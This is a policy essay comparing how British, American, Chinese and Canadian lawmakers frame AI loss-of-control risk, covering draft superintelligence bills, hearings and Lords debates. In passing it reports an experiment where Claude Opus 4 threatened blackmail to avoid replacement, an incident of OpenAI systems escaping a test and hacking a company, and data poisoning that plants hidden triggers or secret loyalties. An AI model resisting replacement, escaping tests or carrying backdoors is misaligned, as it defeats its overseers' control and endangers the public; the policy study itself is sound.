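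MI5 traditionally describes its job as defending the realm, so McCallum was treating an AI system as something that might itself threaten the state. He didn't mention deaths or use the word "sovereignty", but he was concerned with authority rather than ownership. The only remedy he offered was preparation. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in a question to the government, and the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing for the debate in January 2026. The briefing says experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about whether they ever would.

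Ministers answering such questions tended to move from security to competition. In a January 2026 debate on superintelligence, a minister said that Britain's "resilience and strategic advantage" depended on being competitive in AI, according to *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a parliamentary transcript republished by Parallel Parliament. In July another minister told the Lords that the government was developing "our sovereign capability" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is AI ownership sovereignty, which suggests more British AI as the remedy.

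Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a different approach on 30 November 2026, when he gave evidence to the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He read out part of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had just received from the institute's heads. In that passage, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcribed in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also wrote of current safety techniques that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

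Burnham's main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is an argument for sovereignty in the sense of authority, though he didn't use the word. The principle is awkward to take to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, because its members include China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not democratically elected.

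His remedy is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The statement does not mention deaths or propose a ban.

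Burnham also discussed a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that forced services offline, and which he thought AI tools had made possible. The response to it was much more conventional: an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences and a bill with tougher rules for essential services. The same statement also discusses an AI system that nobody can control, but the government has detailed plans only for human attackers.

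### How the British superintelligence bill defines its subject

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, wants a ban on superintelligence. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the group drafted a bill for Britain with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is based on the sovereignty argument and does not mention extinction or deaths.

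Clause 3 defines superintelligence by an AI system's ability to seriously damage Britain's security. The system must be able to do this because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" four authorities in their work: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Unlike most definitions of superintelligence, clause 3 doesn't compare AI with human beings. A system that could disable every military network might qualify even if it wrote bad novels and couldn't do original physics. A brilliant scientific system would not qualify if it had no means of obstructing the authorities.

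The definition also depends on what a system can do, whatever the motives behind its use, so an obedient system controlled by a foreign army or an ambitious general would count just as a misaligned one would. That covers most of the ways a state could lose its authority. The gradual handover of decisions fits less easily, because thousands of modest systems might together leave ministers with little to decide, even though none could displace anybody on its own.

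The five verbs cover acts of very different severity, from displacing the government in a coup to circumventing the police, which a burglar does by avoiding a patrol car. Without the words "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", the clause would cover fairly ordinary criminal software. The draft doesn't define those words, so courts would have to decide what they cover.

More strangely, the list of authorities leaves out Parliament, the courts and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Clause 3 therefore protects the machinery of the state better than the people and laws that machinery is supposed to serve. If a prime minister used an obedient AI system to govern without Parliament, and the army and police went along with it, the system would help overthrow the constitution without obstructing any authority on the list.

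Another provision partly fixes this. The ban binds the Crown, so it applies to the government as well as to companies. Neither the prime minister nor the army could lawfully build a system that met the definition.

This is also how the draft connects a threat to sovereignty with restraint. It rules out racing to build AI at home, because it has no exemption for defence or intelligence work and developers can't use intended benefits as a defence.

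### Precursors and penalties

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because by the time anyone could prove that a system was able to neutralise the armed forces, it might be too late to prosecute. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor".

| Precursor | What the draft includes | Rule | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must keep a register of customers and report their capacity | Civil penalty |
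| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all independently | Developers must take precautions against material improvement | A fine set by regulation |
| Accelerants | AI systems carrying out AI research with "material autonomy" | Ban | Up to life imprisonment |

An AI system has a skill "independently" if people contribute too little to be meaningfully directing it. Someone who only rents servers for the system or carries out its instructions doesn't count as directing it. The required precautions include filtering the training data and making sure that training doesn't reward dangerous behaviour. The minister must explain to Parliament how each precaution would reduce the risk before imposing them, and must then review that explanation at least every six months.

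The rules on skills are harsher than the table suggests. Under clause 7, anyone who sets out to materially improve one of these skills is facilitating the development of superintelligence and could go to prison for life. A developer who improved a skill without meaning to could also be guilty if a court found the developer reckless. The draft presumes that there was a substantial risk once the improvement has occurred, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have taken more care or stopped.

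General improvements in AI often make it better at hacking, so these rules would make it difficult to develop frontier AI in Britain. The ban on automated research would also affect existing practice. The AI Security Institute says in its letter that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models. Under the draft, a person would have to approve the objectives and methods before each important stage. All this makes the bill much broader than a ban on systems that can defeat an army, though supporters may see that as its purpose.

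A company that broke the main ban would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. Courts would have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. Hiding information from the authorities could bring two years in prison. The draft still needs correcting, because the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to clause 13(7), which creates no offence, when it should refer to clause 13(9).

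The Home Secretary, who is responsible for the police and MI5, would enforce the law, whereas the AI Security Institute belongs to the science department. If a system's precursor skills approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would also have to prepare plans for keeping the government and essential infrastructure running after anyone in the world built a superintelligence. Officials would rehearse these plans every six months.

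Those plans are necessary because the ban would not cover a model developed wholly in California or Beijing. It would apply only to projects with a substantial part of their technical or organisational work in Britain, which could include a model that Google DeepMind designed in London and trained abroad. The draft therefore also obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty.

### What happened to the bill

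Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives its title as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security". The version before Parliament has the same stated aim of prohibiting the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. An MP can introduce a bill with only a title and a statement of its purpose, so ControlAI's clauses show what the bill's backers want, but Parliament could debate a different text.

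Sobel told the Commons that Britain could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed anyone to develop a threat such as superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. He used "sovereign" to mean staying in authority, since owning a superintelligence would not help a country that couldn't control it.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the bill's next stage, for 13 November, and the bill has not become law.

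*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against new legislation by saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's point about data centres is stronger, but Britain's lack of them offers no protection against a system built abroad.

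Sobel had earlier proposed a more modest measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister shut down data centres in Britain as a last resort in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can endanger national security by itself, "escape human oversight" and destabilise relations between countries. This definition is narrower than clause 3 and wouldn't cover an AI system that faithfully served a hostile general, because such a system would not have escaped human oversight.

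Sobel argued for the amendment in an article titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". Here too, sovereignty means authority, specifically the power to turn off a machine in Britain. A minister could switch off every data centre in the country without stopping a system running in Texas.

### American plans and bills

The earliest detailed American document combined both arguments. In 2022 the State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, which published it in March 2024 as *Defense in Depth*. The study described people using AI as a weapon and developers losing control of it as threats to national security, and said that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

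Gladstone proposed severe remedies: emergency safeguards, then a federal agency that would license the training of models above a set amount of computing power, and eventually international controls. The report did not represent the State Department's own views, and Congress never created the agency. The report is interesting now mainly because it presented AI to a security audience as both a national security threat and an extinction risk.

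In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The main harm it describes is losing technological leadership to foreign competitors, above all China. It opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". To achieve this, it mostly proposes fewer regulations, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American AI to allied countries.

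The plan calls for the government to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because unpredictable ones are hard to use where lives are at stake. But it contains no scenario in which an AI system takes power. Its idea of security is close to AI ownership sovereignty, but it involves having better technology than anyone else, not just having one's own.

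Two months later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a very different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Companies that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so the bill, like the British draft, would give responsibility for AI to officials who are used to thinking about national survival.

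The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario by how an AI system behaves towards the people responsible for it. A system could meet the definition by acting against its instructions, breaking its operators' rules or changing its own safety limits without permission. This bar is so low that a model that cheated on a test might qualify, as under the European definition that Stix and colleagues criticised, although no government would be in danger. Clause 3 of the British draft has the opposite weakness, because it would not cover a system that constantly disobeyed its developers unless the system could also threaten the state.

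The two definitions suit their purposes. A testing programme needs to detect small failures before they become large ones, whereas a crime punishable by life imprisonment needs a high threshold. The senators' bill is mostly about human authority over machines, but it also covers foreign adversaries weaponising AI. Its definition of superintelligence refers to risks to humanity, so the older argument is still present in the background.

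American lawmakers also took up a shutdown power in 2026, in the AI Kill Switch Act, after OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked another company. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel welcomed their interest because the proposal resembled his own amendment. A shutdown power treats the AI system as the danger. It would be more useful in the United States than in Britain because the United States has so many of the data centres that run frontier AI.

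The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development, prohibit superintelligence and create a new federal agency. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, the agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary's examples of dangerous capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, which both concern control and could occur without any deaths.

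Under the bill, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain precursor traits. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that this would criminalise AI that already exists, which is much the same problem as in the British draft.

The bill has not become law. Out-Law said in September that it was unlikely to advance far, because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured AI development. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but the president could still veto the bill.

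### China's safety framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, advises developers and officials but sets no penalties of its own. A national standards committee wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Much of it deals with familiar problems such as insecure data, harmful content and criminal misuse.

The framework also discusses loss of control in terms a Western AI safety researcher would recognise. AI might make an unexpected leap in ability, acquire resources for itself, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The framework treats this as a possible threat to human survival caused by the AI system itself. It is therefore closer to the mass-death argument than the British bill is, even though it comes from a government that is extremely protective of its authority.

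The proposed remedies are technical standards, monitoring, grading AI systems by risk and keeping people able to intervene. The word "sovereignty" appears separately, in a warning in the framework's first edition, from 2024, about people who use AI to spread false information and interfere in other countries' affairs. This is external sovereignty, which concerns authority rather than ownership of chips, but the threat comes from foreigners using AI rather than from AI itself.

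The framework refers to human control without specifying which humans should have it. For the Chinese authorities, that presumably includes control by the Communist Party. A rule that people must be able to override an AI system would not protect a citizen from police who use the system to watch them.

### How the cause shapes the remedy

The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Harm | Cause | Deaths mentioned? | Remedy | Authority or ownership? |
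|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, 2021 (one sentence) | Unforeseeable changes | Misaligned AI | No | Research and planning | Neither |
| MI5 warning, 2025 | AI evading human control | AI systems | No | Preparation | Authority |
| ControlAI's draft, 2026 | State authorities displaced or made ineffective | AI systems, whoever directs them | No | Ban and treaty | Authority |
| Prime Minister's Office, 2026 | Loss of human control | Self-improving AI and bad actors | No | Guardrails and a G20 agreement | Authority |
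| Gladstone report, 2024 | Weaponised or uncontrolled AI | AI systems and hostile users | Yes, up to extinction | Licensing and limits on computing power | Authority |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | Loss of technological lead | Rival states | Only in passing | Faster development, with some testing | Ownership |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | AI disobeying its operators, among others | AI systems and foreign adversaries | Risks to humanity | Testing before release | Mostly authority |
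| Chinese framework, 2025 | AI competing with people for control | AI systems and people misusing them | Threat to human survival | Standards and human intervention | Authority |

A document's remedy is easier to predict from the cause of the danger it describes than from whether it mentions deaths. The Gladstone report warned of extinction and the British draft doesn't mention it, yet both would put strict legal limits on developers. Where the AI system itself is a large part of the danger, officials and legislators propose to study, test, restrain or ban it. The Action Plan, in which the danger is mainly that another country will get ahead, is the only document whose chief remedy is to speed up AI development.

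These are only eight documents, and they differ in type as well as content. A backbencher's bill can be bold because the government doesn't have to carry it out, while a national strategy has to satisfy the departments responsible for growth and defence. A government can also agree with a bill's supporters about the risk but not about the remedy. In the British government, Burnham agrees with Sobel that AI could escape human control but still prefers guardrails to a ban.

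## How witnesses and legislators make the argument

On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a 100-minute hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee exists to study competition with the CCP, so its members were bound to ask about China, but one of the three witnesses argued that the most advanced AI could endanger the United States no matter who built it. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records how the members responded.

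### Beall's two races

The witness was Mark Beall, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, the consultancy whose 2024 report warned of extinction. By then he ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One is for commercial and military advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems. A country can't win the second race the way it can win the first, because the danger comes from reaching superintelligence.

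Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement. He warned of an "existential crisis", said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and thought the two countries might need a treaty. When he spoke, he described a crisis without calling it existential, proposed a "narrow dialogue" instead of a treaty, and assured members that he was not suggesting a Facebook friend request. The spoken version is longer, so he didn't make these changes to save time. He probably judged that the committee would listen to a warning about loss of control only from someone who clearly wanted to beat China.

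Both versions mix the mass-death argument with the sovereignty argument. Beall said that a superintelligence could destroy electricity grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. The viruses belong to the mass-death argument, but losing the grid or the banking system would make it hard for a government to govern even if most people survived. He didn't use the word "sovereignty", which came up only once in the hearing, when another witness said that American technology would give allies more sovereignty than Chinese technology would. That is an odd use of the word even if sovereignty means owning AI, since the allies would still depend on somebody else's systems.

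Beall sorted his requests under "protect", "promote" and "prepare". To protect American technology, he wanted tighter chip controls, and cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in a year. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services. To promote American technology, he wanted deregulation, exports and much faster adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. To prepare for superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted talks with Beijing about guardrails that each side could verify.

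Promoting AI in this way would speed up the development that the talks were meant to restrain. Beall partly answered this by arguing that a country's lead depends on relative speed, so the United States could proceed more carefully and still stay ahead if it slowed China down. Chip controls would therefore help in both races. But he conceded that existing controls had leaked badly and new ones would take time to work.

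His plan depended on the classified tests, though he mentioned them only briefly. He made the talks conditional on dangerous systems being close, and without good tests nobody could tell when they were. Such tests are hard to design. Another witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, told the committee that one of his company's teams would need about a month to check a single model for a "sleeper agent", meaning hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular word or phrase.

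### Clark and Mahnken on safety and speed

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy, argued that winning the race to build powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient". In his written testimony, Clark (2025) said winning was necessary because AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so systems from authoritarian countries would carry authoritarian values. It wasn't sufficient because people could misuse American systems too, and the systems might do things their creators didn't intend.

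Clark's example of unintended behaviour was an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers gave it a fictional company's emails, implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI company had behaved similarly in tests, but not yet in the real world. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

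That conclusion turns a danger common to every country's models into a reason for American leadership, and his evidence doesn't support it. Anthropic had put 24 questions about biological weapons to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which refused to answer four. Two Claude models refused 12 and 13. This suggests that Anthropic took more care to prevent misuse, although its models still answered about half the questions. The test didn't measure whether American companies could control a system that resisted them. OpenAI's hacking incident a year later suggests that managing the problem at home is harder than Clark implied.

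Clark asked for much the same things as Beall, except for the talks with Beijing. He wanted stronger chip controls, faster adoption of AI across the government, and more testing capacity at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. He also said the country needed 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Anthropic stood to gain from most of this, since it competes with the Chinese companies that the chip controls hold back and was already supplying all 18 American intelligence agencies. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but Anthropic had little reason to recommend that the government buy less AI.

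Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, worried most about slowing down. Mahnken (2025) saw two ways for the United States to fail. It could carelessly let China take its data and inventions, or it could "take counsel of our fears" and lose momentum. He told the committee he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. Less than three months later, China published its safety framework, which warned about loss of control.

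Yet Mahnken also gave the hearing's best description of a state handing over its decisions. He said the Chinese army treats war as a science with correct answers, so its commanders might let algorithms decide for them. They might start a war because an AI wrongly predicted that they could win. He saw this only as a Chinese weakness, but American commanders may also trust AI too much if they adopt it as fast as Beall and Clark wanted.

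Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Mahnken said "Absolutely". Clark said he had seen no trade-off so far, and that airbags and seat belts had helped American companies sell more cars. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be compulsory for high-risk systems, Clark replied that it was too early. Although he had earlier said he had seen no trade-off, he added that the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving quickly.

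The comparison with cars doesn't fit loss of control very well. Drivers pay for airbags because airbags protect them, but an AI company's customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect everyone else. That weaker incentive is the usual argument for making precautions compulsory.

### What the committee took up

| Request | Witnesses | Response from members |
|---|---|---|
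| Tighter chip controls | All three | Strong interest; the chairman promoted his own bill on tracking chips |
| More electricity | Clark | Strong interest from both parties |
| Faster government adoption | Beall, Clark | Some support, including a bill for a government-wide AI plan |
| Federal testing of models | Beall, Clark | Khanna asked about making it compulsory |
| Classified tests for loss of control | Beall | No questions |
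| Talks with Beijing on superintelligence | Beall | No questions, but one about a broader agreement |

The members also discussed loss of control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. He said that nobody should release human-level AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe, and that he was working on a bill to that effect. But within a minute or so he was describing the threat as a Chinese one, saying that China was making an all-out push to dominate such AI, which would try to "surveil and suppress us".

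Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked Beall which red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall said that the danger would start when an AI system could build its own successors, which is true of any country's system. Moran agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race. In the same set of questions, he had also asked how the United States could best harness automated AI research, which leads directly to the capability Beall warned about.

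Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted to pursue dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for all the others. In effect, he treated the race to superintelligence as a larger version of the commercial and military race, and assumed the winner would control what it built.

Seth Moulton, another Democrat, came closest to taking up Beall's request for talks. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI, mainly to restrain America's adversaries, and asked which rules should be non-negotiable. Mahnken said the world was "so far from that" and named no rules. Beall said the United States needed to know what it wanted on nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, and Moulton's time ran out after that answer.

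Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the best question about loss of control. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, with consequences for everybody else, and whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. This is the sovereignty argument without the assumption that a government will control the AI. If she is right to worry, a lead over China would not protect the United States, and American safety rules would not be enough either. But her time was up too, and the chairman asked the witnesses to answer in writing, so nobody discussed the question at the hearing.

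### Later hearings in Washington and Ottawa

The committee returned to AI on 16 April 2026 with a hearing about Chinese theft. One witness was Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) described how Chinese companies copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million such exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

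Mahmood's most interesting point for the sovereignty argument was about "model poisoning", in which an attacker plants text in the material that developers use to train a model. He cited an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Researchers have so far only theorised about a more ambitious version, in which the model would acquire a "secret loyalty" and quietly work for the attacker all the time. If China were the attacker, American officials or commanders who relied on the model would be taking advice from Beijing without knowing it. The US would lose some control over its own decisions without anyone dying, and the AI wouldn't need to be anywhere near superintelligent.

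Mahmood asked for security standards at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and simulated attacks led by the National Security Agency. He also wanted Congress to give CAISI between $50 million and $100 million a year. CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had at most 30 full-time staff, so Clark's request of ten months earlier had made little progress. Mahmood made no argument about misaligned AI or extinction, and he proposed no limits on what American companies could build. Still, some of his measures would also help against misaligned AI, because testing a model for a secret loyalty means looking for a hidden goal, and such a goal is just as dangerous if it arose by accident.

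Canadian legislators talk about sovereignty much more readily, but they mean several things by it. On 3 December 2025 an MP on the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) said that earlier witnesses had called the uncontrollable use of AI a danger to a country's sovereignty. He asked Matthew da Mota, who co-wrote the Ottawa scenarios, to elaborate. Da Mota took this as a question about hostile countries. He called AI "kind of the ultimate underminer of sovereignty", because nobody can properly hold it to account for how it processes information. He also mentioned cyberattacks and weapons, but wasn't certain that AI made a major cyberattack more likely.

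Earlier in the meeting, da Mota had talked about "epistemic sovereignty", a country's ability to control how it produces knowledge. His colleague Vas Bednar wondered whether the real threat to Canada was President Trump or a handful of American technology companies. Nobody raised the possibility of an AI system taking power for itself, although da Mota had written about it.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) on 26 January that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety. He wanted Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. When one MP raised digital sovereignty, he agreed that Canada needed its own data centres in case the United States cut off access. Another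 MP, Luc Thériault, asked whether it was a losing strategy to keep building defences against ever more powerful systems. Tessari L'Allié said that it was, in the long run, because no country could defend itself against a superintelligence. On his view, Canadian data centres would protect the country against a US cutoff but not against an AI system that nobody could control.

### Extinction and security in the House of Lords

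British peers debated superintelligence repeatedly in January and February 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the 8 January debate with the MI5 warning, which had not mentioned deaths. He then went straight to the 2023 statement on extinction (Hansard, 2026). He asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to seek an international ban. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, also spoke of extinction.

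Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, made a sovereignty argument that didn't depend on extinction or superintelligence. She pointed to a £240 million contract for the American company Palantir to help the Ministry of Defence with operational decisions. A state that can't inspect such systems or stop using them, she argued, has lost its sovereignty. She expected AI to escape control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible", and she wanted British audits, more British suppliers and "the ultimate power to say no".

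Kidron connects owning technology with keeping authority, which British ministers usually treat as separate matters. She argues that ownership matters because it lets a government refuse. But ownership alone is not enough, since a British company could sell the ministry a system just as hard to inspect as a foreign one.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a second debate on 29 January by asking for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He warned of biological weapons that could kill millions, but he based his case for an agreement on the risk of losing control (Hansard, 2026). He said that armed forces that adopted AI for an advantage could lose control of their own weapons, that countries could lose control of critical infrastructure, and that no country had an interest in either. He pointed out that states had agreed arms treaties at equally tense times, including a nuclear treaty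 in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

Most supporters of a moratorium combined the two arguments. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned of a small group seizing power, a repressive regime that might last for generations, AI systems taking over power grids, and the elimination of humanity. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, combined them in a single request that the government "formally acknowledge extinction risk from superintelligent AI as a national security priority".

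Ten people spoke before the minister replied, and about half of them supported a moratorium or a ban. Most of the others accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium was workable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought one highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable and suggested giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test models. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that Britain would restrict itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on, and he expected whoever developed the technology first to take everything.

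Markham was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. His stronger point was that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so cheats could ignore any agreement. Goldsmith had implied the opposite three weeks earlier, when he noted that advanced AI depends on scarce chip-making machines and enormous data centres. For now the evidence favours Goldsmith. If Clark was right that frontier AI would need 50 gigawatts, it would be very hard to hide from satellites and even harder to run from a terrorist hideout. Markham could still prove right if better methods make powerful systems much cheaper to build.

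### The campaign behind the speeches

Many of these peers had help from ControlAI, the group behind the draft superintelligence bill. It has organised a cross-party campaign of MPs and peers who want the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to security. In January Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put the number of supporters at more than 100. It has since passed 125, which is still fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. He said the campaign's proposals include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a requirement that developers demonstrate a system's safety before deployment.

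The campaign uses both arguments. Its supporters often cite the 2023 statement on extinction in their speeches, while demanding that ministers treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, also combines the two in an article for RUSI, a defence think tank. Politicians have an obvious reason to do this, since the risk of extinction makes the subject seem urgent and calling it a security matter gives them a department to send it to.

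Fairfax, Hunt and Foster all thanked ControlAI for its support, and Baroness Ritchie thanked it for its briefings. When Baroness Cass spoke on 8 January, other peers had already used some of the quotations she had prepared. A speaker in each debate cited the same remark by Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Campaigns commonly brief politicians, and there is nothing improper about it, but it means that similar speeches don't show that the speakers reached their views independently.

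The speakers in the two debates had chosen to take part, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues, and neither debate ended in a vote. American committees invite witnesses to suit the subject of the hearing, and members often use their five minutes to promote their own bills. The transcripts are good evidence that politicians of several parties will now talk about losing control of AI without embarrassment. They also show how easily a question about AI becomes one about China. They can't show whether anyone changed their mind, or which argument was persuasive when a speaker warned of both lost sovereignty and mass death.

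### How ministers answered

Fairfax had asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction. Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, didn't use the word "extinction". He said that MI5's warning made advanced AI relevant to national security, the economy and public safety, and that it was about responsibility, not science fiction. He told peers who worried about relying on American companies that Britain should aim for "resilience and strategic advantage, not total self-reliance". He admitted that American companies supply most of the frontier models, and said that Britain had signed agreements with several developers to secure access to them.

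On 26 January the minister answered another question about superintelligence more directly, saying that the AI Security Institute was tracking capabilities that "would test the limits of human control", according to Westminster Brief. Three days later Baroness Lloyd replied to Hunt's call for a moratorium. She described the institute's work at length, including tests of more than 30 models, but neither accepted nor openly rejected the moratorium. She ended by arguing that Britain should aim to lead the world in developing and using AI, and that this would "keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported this as a way of dismissing Hunt's request.

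Lloyd didn't explain how a strong British AI industry would protect the country from a system that nobody could control. She mentioned more than £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies and £15 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, which suggests that industry was the priority. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Security Institute has its own budget. Mahmood put the institute's total funding at about eleven times that of its American counterpart.

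Leong returned on 3 February to answer Baroness Berger, and Hansard (2026) records an exchange that sums up the government's approach under Burnham's predecessor. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy California and make developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong said the government had to do more, then listed the investment unit, a plan to teach some 10 million people to use AI, and support for small businesses. Earlier in the session he had mentioned the institute's tests for deception and self-replication, which developers were free to refuse.

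## What surveys and message tests show about its persuasive power

People who try to win governments over to AI safety policy disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some think American policymakers see hardly any difference between a national security crisis and human extinction, since either would demand action. An advocate can then warn that AI might cause a security emergency or overthrow the government, and presumably sound less alarmist. But "a security emergency" could mean almost anything, and an official may picture a war with China rather than an AI system that nobody controls. Mentioning extinction narrows the possibilities but doesn't explain how a misaligned AI would gain power, so advocates have to describe the takeover either way.

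Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want advocates to state the danger plainly. Soares gives four reasons in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* First, people notice when a speaker is hiding something, and arguments that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound odd. Second, plain talk is received better than campaigners expect. At one dinner, after other guests had raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official said he was far more worried about self-improving AI that might kill everyone and that somebody might build within three years. Third, measures against deepfakes or terrorists won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

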